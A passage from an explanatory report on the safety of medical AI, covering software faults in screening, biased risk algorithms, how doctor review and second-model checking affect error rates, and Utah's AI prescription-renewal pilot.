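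A woman who doesn't get an invitation has little reason to suspect a fault. In a survey of 2,496 of the women, 14% said they had noticed a missing invitation before the news came out, and only a quarter of those had raised it with anyone. These figures are rough, because the women chose whether to respond and most had not missed an invitation under the programme's usual rules. The programme screens about 2 million women a year, so over the years the fault lasted, the 5,000 real cases amount to roughly 1 in 3,600, too few to stand out in national statistics.

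In March 2017, one screening unit noticed that the software ignored women's month of birth. The unit asked the supplier for a correction, but the supplier replied that the algorithm was working as designed. Officials at Public Health England found the problem with the trial the following winter while checking something else in a database introduced in 2016, which let them see screening records from the whole country for the first time.

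The same central records let officials contact nearly 196,000 women within about two weeks of the announcement. The records also let the officials' own mistake reach many of these women. The review estimated that about 129,000 were wrongly told that they might have missed a screening.

Scotland's separate system had its own fault. An audit prompted by the English announcement found that 1,762 women had missed their final invitation because delays had built up over the years. Having separate systems had not prevented the problem, but the news from England helped people find it in Scotland.

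### Two AI models that left patients out

American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and many use an algorithm to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that covered about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile for the extra help, while those between the 55th and 96th needed a doctor's input.

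The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its designers had used as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients tend to receive less treatment than equally ill white patients, so their care cost less and they got lower scores. Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those put forward automatically, compared with an estimated 46.5% if the algorithm had not been biased.

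If these percentages applied to all 70 million patients, about 600,000 Black patients a year would have lost an automatic place to somebody healthier. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages come from the researchers' sample. Some of those patients may still have been given a place through their doctors, and the figure doesn't show how many became sicker because they missed the extra help.

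The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so the usual test of accuracy would not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer's team found it because they could compare the scores with records of patients' illnesses. Outsiders can seldom do this because, as the team notes, companies usually keep such algorithms private.

Patients are also unlikely to complain about a programme that nobody offered them, while a refusal is easier to notice. In 2023, patients and relatives of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it denied coverage by relying on an AI algorithm with a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth disputes the error rate and says that clinicians make the decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*.

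The second model, at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, predicted which cancer patients were likely to die and reminded their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. During the Covid-19 pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, an example of the data shift described earlier. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that a routine technical check revealed the decline.

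Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the model, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Some of those conversations might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy. An oncologist who received no reminder couldn't tell whether the patient was at low risk or the model had made a mistake. The oncologist could still start the conversation without a reminder, which would not be possible if the model had replaced the oncologist.

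### Whether shared faults are easier to repair

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, had also worked on an experiment that sent employers similar résumés under names such as Jamal and Brendan. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the two studies. The résumé experiment found racial bias on average but couldn't show that any particular firm was at fault. Even when bias is found, training people to overcome it seems to have a modest effect at best. In the medical study, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that reduced it by 86% on one measure.

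*Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) adds that people have to specify an algorithm far more precisely than they usually specify a human decision, which gives investigators more to examine. The paper suggests this could make discrimination easier to detect if laws and regulations change to allow it. Mullainathan also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent support for his argument.

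A model's large number of patients should also make its faults easier to detect. Suppose 2% of patients do badly anyway, and a fault adds another 1 in 1,000. Somebody would have to follow about 78,000 patients before the number of bad outcomes exceeded the expected number by two standard deviations. The model in the first example handles that many patients in a day. A doctor with an equally rare fault would need almost 18 years to see them, and a mistake shared by the whole profession can last even longer, as the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts did.

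This advantage disappears if nobody records what happened to the patients, or if the only evidence comes from the faulty system. The Therac-25's screen showed a low dose during an overdose, so Hager had to measure the radiation with a separate instrument. Obermeyer's team needed records of illness as well as cost, and the staff in Pennsylvania needed to know which patients had died.

Full replacement could make this evidence harder to get. Suppose a model tells the woman with chest pain that she has reflux and writes this in her record. If she dies at home, or a hospital treats her heart attack without telling the clinic, the clinic's records will show only reflux, and an auditor relying on them would count the case as a success.

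Repair can also take longer than Mullainathan's comparison suggests. AECL denied that its machine could cause an overdose. In England, officials reported the screening anomaly to a research committee on 10 January 2018. The corrected trial software didn't go into use until 27 September, though staff had added other checks by then. The new version of the care-management algorithm began as a prototype, which health systems then had to adopt. The researchers offered to help them free of charge, and Mullainathan says many accepted.

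Many hospitals may not be equipped to look for faults. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said he didn't believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. At Stanford, an audit of two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work spread over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American. If the fault in the first example lasted eight to ten months, it would affect 24,000 to 30,000 patients instead of 6,000.

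A correction can also create a new problem everywhere at once. The 2013 specification was meant to clarify the screening rules, but one inaccurate sentence in it changed the standard for every unit in England. The 2018 corrections then forced the trial's researchers to change their main analysis and exclude some women who had joined since 2016. In the commercial systems described earlier, one update fixed 78 shared failures and introduced 78 others.

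Mullainathan is probably right that a known fault is easier to remove from software than from thousands of people, at least if the company that owns the software cooperates. These cases give less support to the idea that shared faults are easier to find. The care-management bias was easy to measure once researchers had the right data, but the missed screening invitations went on for nine years in a system with central rules and regular reports.

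### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Besides the staged release described earlier, engineers commonly limit the damage from a fault through monitoring and rollback. They keep measuring performance after the release, and return to an earlier version if the new one goes wrong.

A staged release can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose again that 2% of patients do badly anyway and the fault harms another 1 in 1,000. Among the first 10,000 patients, the fault would cause about 10 bad outcomes on top of the usual 200. The usual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the new version would probably pass.

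Testers would be more likely to find a fault if they checked the affected group separately, but they would have to think of doing so. Suppose the fault affects only patients with a particular condition, who make up 1 in 200 of the total, and harms a fifth of them. The first 10,000 patients would include 50 with the condition, and about 11 of them would do badly, when the testers would normally expect one. A distinctive injury, such as a radiation burn, could reveal a fault from a single case if somebody reported it and the manufacturer took the report seriously.

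The table gives a judgement of what each method would have done in the four cases.

| Case | Staged release | Monitoring | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 (ordinary software) | Probably would have missed the fault, since Tyler treated over 500 patients before its first accident | Could have caught it with independent dose measurements and a shared list of accidents | Would have helped only by returning to machines with hardware protection |
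| Breast screening (ordinary software and manual errors) | Could have shown that the software didn't match the 2013 specification | Found the anomaly once national data were available | Could have removed the 2013 wording, but not the manual errors |
| Care-management algorithm (AI) | Could have caught the bias if testers had compared patients' illnesses by race | Could have caught it with the same comparison, but not by checking costs alone | Wouldn't have helped if earlier versions also predicted cost |
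| Pennsylvania mortality model (AI) | Couldn't have caught a decline that began after release | Did catch it | Wouldn't have helped, because the model hadn't got worse through an update |

Rollback does worst because it only removes faults that arrived with an update. Monitoring does best, but only when it includes information the system didn't produce. Some experts interviewed for Scientific American suggested using one AI system to monitor another, with a person supervising both. That would cost more, and it would help less if the two systems tended to make the same mistakes.

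How often a hospital checks also matters. If a fault can begin at any time, it will on average have lasted half the interval between checks by the time of the next one. In the example with 100 affected patients a day, the fault would reach an average of about 18,000 people with yearly checks and about 1,500 with monthly checks. If it takes another 14 days to learn how each patient fared, the monthly figure rises to about 2,900. These figures assume that the first check finds the fault and that someone fixes it immediately.

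It can take years to learn whether a missed cancer screening did any harm, so even weekly checks on deaths would reveal the fault far too late. A screening programme has to monitor something earlier, such as whether every woman due an invitation received one. For that it needs a list of those women from a source other than the software that sends the invitations, because a woman missing from the software's own list won't appear in its count of failures.

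## Whether a doctor who checks the output catches the errors

Monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached some patients. A doctor who reads each answer before anyone acts on it could catch an error with the first patient, which is one reason the AMA and the ACP want doctors to keep the final decision. Emanuel and his co-authors expect this safeguard to backfire once AI is better than doctors at a task.

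### When review helps

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to a share e of patients, and a doctor reviews every answer. Let m be the chance that a wrong answer gets past the doctor, and c the chance that the doctor replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The error rate after review is

e × m + (1 − e) × c

A doctor's review lowers the error rate if it removes more errors than it adds, which means e × (1 − m) must be greater than (1 − e) × c. Here e is the AI's error rate, m is the share of its errors that the doctor misses, and c is the share of its correct outputs that the doctor changes to wrong ones.

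Take a doctor who corrects 60% of a model's errors (so m is 40%) and spoils 2% of its correct answers. For 1,000 patients:

| | Model wrong about 10% | Model wrong about 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Correct answers the doctor spoils | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 58 | about 28 |

The same doctor removes nearly half of the weaker model's errors but increases the better model's errors by about 40%. The doctor's review makes no difference to the total number of errors when the model is wrong about 3.2% of patients. Improving a model can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, unless the reviewer also becomes more reluctant to overrule it.

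The formula doesn't include the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who would misdiagnose 15% of patients alone can still improve the results of a model that misdiagnoses 10%, because an independent second opinion can be more useful than an accurate one. Even an excellent diagnostician doesn't improve the results by approving every output without reading it.

The count of errors is also an incomplete measure, because some errors do more harm than others. With the better model, the doctor removes 12 errors and adds about 20. Checking still reduces total harm if the 12 are on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the 20, which could easily be true if doctors mostly notice dangerous advice.

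Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output that should be rejected, raises m. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, who studies AI at Brunel University of London, suggests one cause is that agreeing can feel safer, since a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI has to defend that decision. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises c. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after hearing that it was more accurate, and that experts did so most. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial, who often rejected good advice, may be an example. The same doctor can accept bad advice that sounds plausible and reject good advice that sounds odd.

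### Planted errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan provides the most direct evidence on m. It appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2026, according to Jan Beger in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 got recommendations without errors.

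About 70% of the participants consulted the model, GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers supplied the errors.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

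These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half the cases in the flawed group had none. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, they got only about 62% of the altered cases right. That puts m at roughly 40%, the figure in the worked example. It was probably higher among physicians who read the advice, because those who never opened it could not be misled by it.

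These doctors avoided most of the planted errors, but they still got far more cases wrong than they would have with good advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so we don't know how they would have done on their own. The errors were also much more common than a good model's would be. Doctors might become suspicious if every second case contained a mistake, but they may hardly read an answer after approving 49 correct ones in a row.

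### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

The Pakistani trial can't show whether a doctor and a model together do better than the model alone. Advocates of autonomous AI most often cite a result from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to epocrates, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92%, while physicians who used it reached 76%. Physicians without it scored 74%, so access to the model barely improved physicians' scores.

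One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to get good answers out of GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version instructed to analyse the case separately, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and comment on each diagnosis. The team used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, with 70 physicians. The physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

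The gap between assisted doctors and the AI had shrunk from 16 points to between 2 and 5, although the older figures are medians and the newer ones are means. Everett and colleagues credit the new design, but this trial also had fewer physicians using generative AI for the first time (8%, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

The largest of these trials used a much newer model. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians to write plans for the NOHARM cases, the Stanford consultations described earlier. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked, in varied order. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians couldn't easily distort the comparison.

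Physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they could use AI, but many AI systems scored higher still on their own. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one in the score, so trivial omissions alone don't explain the doctors' lower scores.

The transcripts of 222 cases in which 72 physicians consulted GPT-5.4 may explain this. The physicians averaged only 1.8 messages per case and often left GPT-5.4's useful suggestions out of their plans. They also thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have beaten both those plans and GPT-5.4's advice as the physicians had used it.

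This tested assistance rather than review, because the physicians wrote their own plans and chose what to ask. A doctor who has to approve or reject a finished plan might keep more of the AI's good advice, but also more of its mistakes, because deleting a line takes more effort than leaving it. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a reviewer would often need to notice what is missing from the plan.

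Hindustan Times reports that in a review of 52 studies, clinicians who used AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. It adds that fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. According to Medical Economics, the review concluded that the teams did not outperform AI alone. This only partly supports the *JAMA* essay, because failing to improve on the AI's results is different from making them worse.

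### Breast screening in Sweden

All of these trials used written cases. The MASAI trial studied real patients in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to the usual two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

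| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (found after a clear screening, before the next) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the counts of interval cancers and a 44% drop in the radiologists' reading work. The 95% confidence interval for the interval cancer rate ran from 35% lower with AI to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, but it didn't show that AI prevented interval cancers.

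Some of the gain in sensitivity may not help patients, either. Going by the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so were probably slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, though finding them early may still help. A few might never have harmed the woman, and finding those can only lead to needless treatment.

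MASAI is good evidence that radiologists with AI can match or beat radiologists without it while doing much less work. It provides little evidence about full replacement, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The 44% cut in reading implies that nearly nine women in ten had one reader instead of two. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved the AI's results or made them worse. The trial also doesn't contradict Emanuel and his co-authors, because they make an exception for radiology.

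### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer has to know enough to recognise a mistake, and doctors may lose that knowledge if software does most of the work. The evidence people usually cite for deskilling in medicine is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

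Four Polish centres introduced AI software for detecting polyps in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń's team compared 795 of these unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Zhou's summary for gastroenterologists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

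A drop of a fifth in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was observational, so other causes are possible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out on the Science Media Centre Spain page that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. After the team adjusted for the measured differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period, but adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

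Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that they meant the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

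A changed habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would weaken the safeguard almost as much, because a doctor who waits for the software to mark something isn't searching for what it missed. But the study doesn't measure this directly, since it counted what doctors found without AI, not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

Suppose deskilling is real, and the reviewer in the worked example comes to correct only 40% of errors instead of 60%, while still spoiling 2% of correct answers. The break-even error rate would rise from 3.2% to 4.8%, so for models with error rates between those figures, review would add more errors than it removed, where it used to remove more than it added. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A hospital would need those records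 to know whether its reviewers are getting worse.

### Whether a human makes a better system worse

The *JAMA* essay bases its premise mainly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Pairing people with AI improved the results when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI alone did better.

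This is well supported as a description of what usually happens. Goh's trial fits it, and so does Wu's, which used a model released three years later and a score that accounts for severity. But it is wrong as a general rule, because the formula allows a weaker reviewer to improve a stronger model. The essay's own chess analogy illustrates this. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, but the essay gives 2017 as the date by which AI alone had surpassed the best human-AI teams. If the teams stayed ahead until shortly before that, people spent years improving the play of machines that could beat them.

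Nobody knows how long such a period would last in medicine, or whether it has already ended for some tasks. Chess players also learn the result of every game, while a doctor who overrules a model may never hear what happened to the patient. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that human-AI teams did relatively better where participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. When people got this feedback and the AI explained its answers, teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Explanations without feedback were strongly linked to worse results, presumably because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. The experiments being compared may differ in other ways, so feedback might not be the whole cause. But the finding suggests that a hospital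 could make its reviewers more useful by regularly telling them which of their overrulings had been correct.

There is also evidence that doctors have knowledge that the models lack. In a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, combining human expertise with AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and AI making different mistakes. Wu's calculation about adding the AI's advice to the physicians' plans supports the same conclusion. Both gains came from combining the doctor's contribution with the AI's, which doctors have so far not done well when they see the AI's answer and then decide for themselves.

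Emanuel and his co-authors are therefore probably right about the most common arrangement, in which a doctor gets an answer from a better model with little feedback and no indication of when to distrust it. They conclude that the doctor should step aside, but another response is to improve the arrangement. Everett's trial suggests that this can make the loss too small to detect, at least in a trial of that size. There is also less evidence about treatment decisions than about diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found that most of them concerned the interpretation of diagnostic information.

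### Every case, flagged cases or an independent reading

Most people who speak of a human in the loop mean a doctor who reviews every case. This is expensive, and Wu and colleagues doubt that people can keep it up as AI systems produce more recommendations. A hospital could instead ask doctors to review only the cases that a warning system flags. Or it could have a doctor read each case before seeing the AI's answer and ask a colleague to settle any disagreement.

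The table uses invented numbers to compare these arrangements for 10,000 patients and a yes-or-no diagnosis that the model gets wrong 2% of the time. The reviewing doctor again corrects 60% of the errors and makes 2% of the correct answers wrong. The flags mark a tenth of the patients, including 120 of the 200 the model gets wrong. The doctor who reads independently misdiagnoses 10% of the patients the model gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong, and the colleague settles 90% of disagreements correctly.

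| Arrangement | Readings by doctors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 |
| Doctor reviews every answer | 10,000 | 276 |
| Doctor reviews flagged answers | 1,000 | 146 |
| Doctor reads independently, colleague settles disagreements | 11,160 | 136 |

Reviewing only the flagged answers takes a tenth of the work of reviewing all of them, and it leaves far fewer errors because the doctor has fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. But this depends on the flags picking out likely errors. If they marked a random tenth of the patients, 208 errors would remain, slightly more than with no review. A model's own confidence may be a poor basis for flagging, since the chatbots in the psychiatric test described earlier were highly confident about every emergency they missed.

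Flags from other models look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training read ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. Three contained planted errors, the same proportion as in the Pakistani trial. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged across three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

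The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch, because there is no reason for another model to share a mistake that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answer. When the mistakes are real, LLMs that get the same question wrong often choose the same wrong answer, so the light could be green despite the error.

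An independent reading protects against automation bias because a doctor can't defer to an answer she hasn't seen. It also keeps her in practice. Its advantage in the table shrinks if she tends to make the same mistakes as the model. If she is wrong about 30% of the patients whom the model gets wrong, while her overall error rate stays at 10%, about 168 errors remain instead of 136. In that case, independent reading leaves more errors than good flags do and takes eleven times as much work.

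Everett's trial compared the two orders directly, and its results weaken the case for independent reading. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Among those who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised the score for these decisions in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. But GPT-4 was mostly right about these cases, so its influence mostly helped. The Pakistani trial shows how harmful the same influence can be when the advice is wrong. No trial described here has tested both orders with planted errors.

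The clinician's answer also sometimes influenced the AI's, even though the AI had instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to withhold each one's answer from the other.

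### A second model as the checker

A model doesn't get tired and can check every case at little cost, so a hospital might replace the human reviewer with a second model. By the same formula, the second model is useful if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

Wu and colleagues tested teams of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the NOHARM cases. In some teams, a model reviewed its own answer. In others, a second model revised the first model's answer, or several models answered separately and another combined their answers. Teams did not always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. A weak final reviewer can delete good advice or add bad advice, just as a doctor can.

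Models did better when they reviewed another company's model than when they reviewed themselves, by an average of 2.6 percentage points with the same final reviewer and the same number of models. This fits the earlier evidence that models from different developers make somewhat more independent errors. The difference is modest, though, and Wu and colleagues found that the choice of final reviewer mattered more, so a hospital should not pick a weaker checker just because it comes from a different company.

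A hospital that fully replaced its doctors would naturally want the strongest available model both to write the answer and to check it, but using one model for both gives up the benefit of a checker from a different developer. On these results, the hospital would do better to use another company's model for the first draft and the strongest model for the final review. It would also have to repeat the test after every update, since an update could change which model is strongest.

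A second model also can't supply a fact that is missing from the record. If the woman with chest pain didn't mention that the tightness gets worse on the stairs, the second model may approve the first model's advice to wait until morning, and so may a nurse who reads only the message and the draft reply. The nurse could find this out by phoning her, and an AI system could do so by asking her more questions before anyone approves the reply.

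## Where AI already acts without a doctor, and what safety has been shown

A few AI systems already make medical decisions that take effect before any clinician approves them, and others are scheduled to. Each has a narrow task. The evidence behind them varies a lot, from a trial that compared a system with expert graders to a measure of how often a system agreed with the company's own doctors.

### Eye screening and insulin doses

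Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina before a person notices any change in their sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for this damage (diabetic retinopathy) without a specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

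Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind that decision in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with expert grading of more detailed images. The software detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. Missing one in eight heart attacks would be intolerable, but retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so next year's screening offers another chance to catch it. That chance is smaller if the same software reads the new images, because it may miss the same patient again.

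The software isn't meant for people who already have a diagnosis of retinopathy or symptoms such as blurred vision. It also doesn't screen for glaucoma, which an eye doctor might notice in the same patient.

In UpDoc, the insulin system described earlier, a clinician prescribes the insulin and limits the doses the fixed protocol can choose. Because the LLM only handles the conversation, it can't invent a dosing rule. It could still record a blood sugar reading of 58 as 258, and the protocol might then raise a dose it should have cut, but only within the clinician's limits.

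### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so a company can test an AI product. The first medical use it authorised was renewing prescriptions, in a pilot with the startup Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 a renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with the dispensing records in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also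 asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It is doubtful that the list excludes every drug that needs such monitoring, because it includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and lists thyroid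 tests among the useful results that a dispensing record lacks.

The original list also included flecainide, one of the heart-rhythm drugs that turned out to kill patients who had had a heart attack. Some people with otherwise healthy hearts still take it safely. If one of them has a heart attack, continuing the drug becomes dangerous, but a record of filled prescriptions might not show the heart attack, so the patient would have to tell the software about it. Utah-licensed clinicians had reviewed the list before the launch and left flecainide on it. The state later removed the drug, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

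The contract has three phases. In phase one, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% a month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, which conflicts with the contract.) Phase one was originally supposed to cover the first 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the next phase. This is a sensible change, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills provide very little evidence about how safely the AI renews blood thinners.

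Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, where the system acts under review, so it was not yet autonomous by the definition used here. Even in the later phases, a pharmacist fills the prescription and can send it back to a physician.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the first five months. As Fierce Healthcare reports it, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one physician accepted the AI's decision for 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the others too cautious.

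For every 100 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case, physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI referred the case, physician thought this too cautious | 9 |

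The 91% agreement rate is a better guide than the 97% rate. For the 97% rate, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. If the second physician had also reviewed the accepted renewals and questioned 9% of them, another six of the 66 would have been in dispute.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made, which is when automation bias is most likely. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, adds that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors who both approve renewals quickly will also agree with each other most of the time.

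Safety also depends on how much harm the system's errors could cause, not only on how often it agrees with physicians. If continuing the wrong drug does more harm than a delay, the two renewals in 100 that neither physician accepted matter more than the nine unnecessary referrals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident by then. Outside researchers manipulated the company's system into producing unsafe output, but the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

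### The Medical Licensing Board and the College of Physicians

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years. Its chair, Alan Smith, had told the state in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

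The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is a good defence of phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the renewals without a physician that would begin in phase two.

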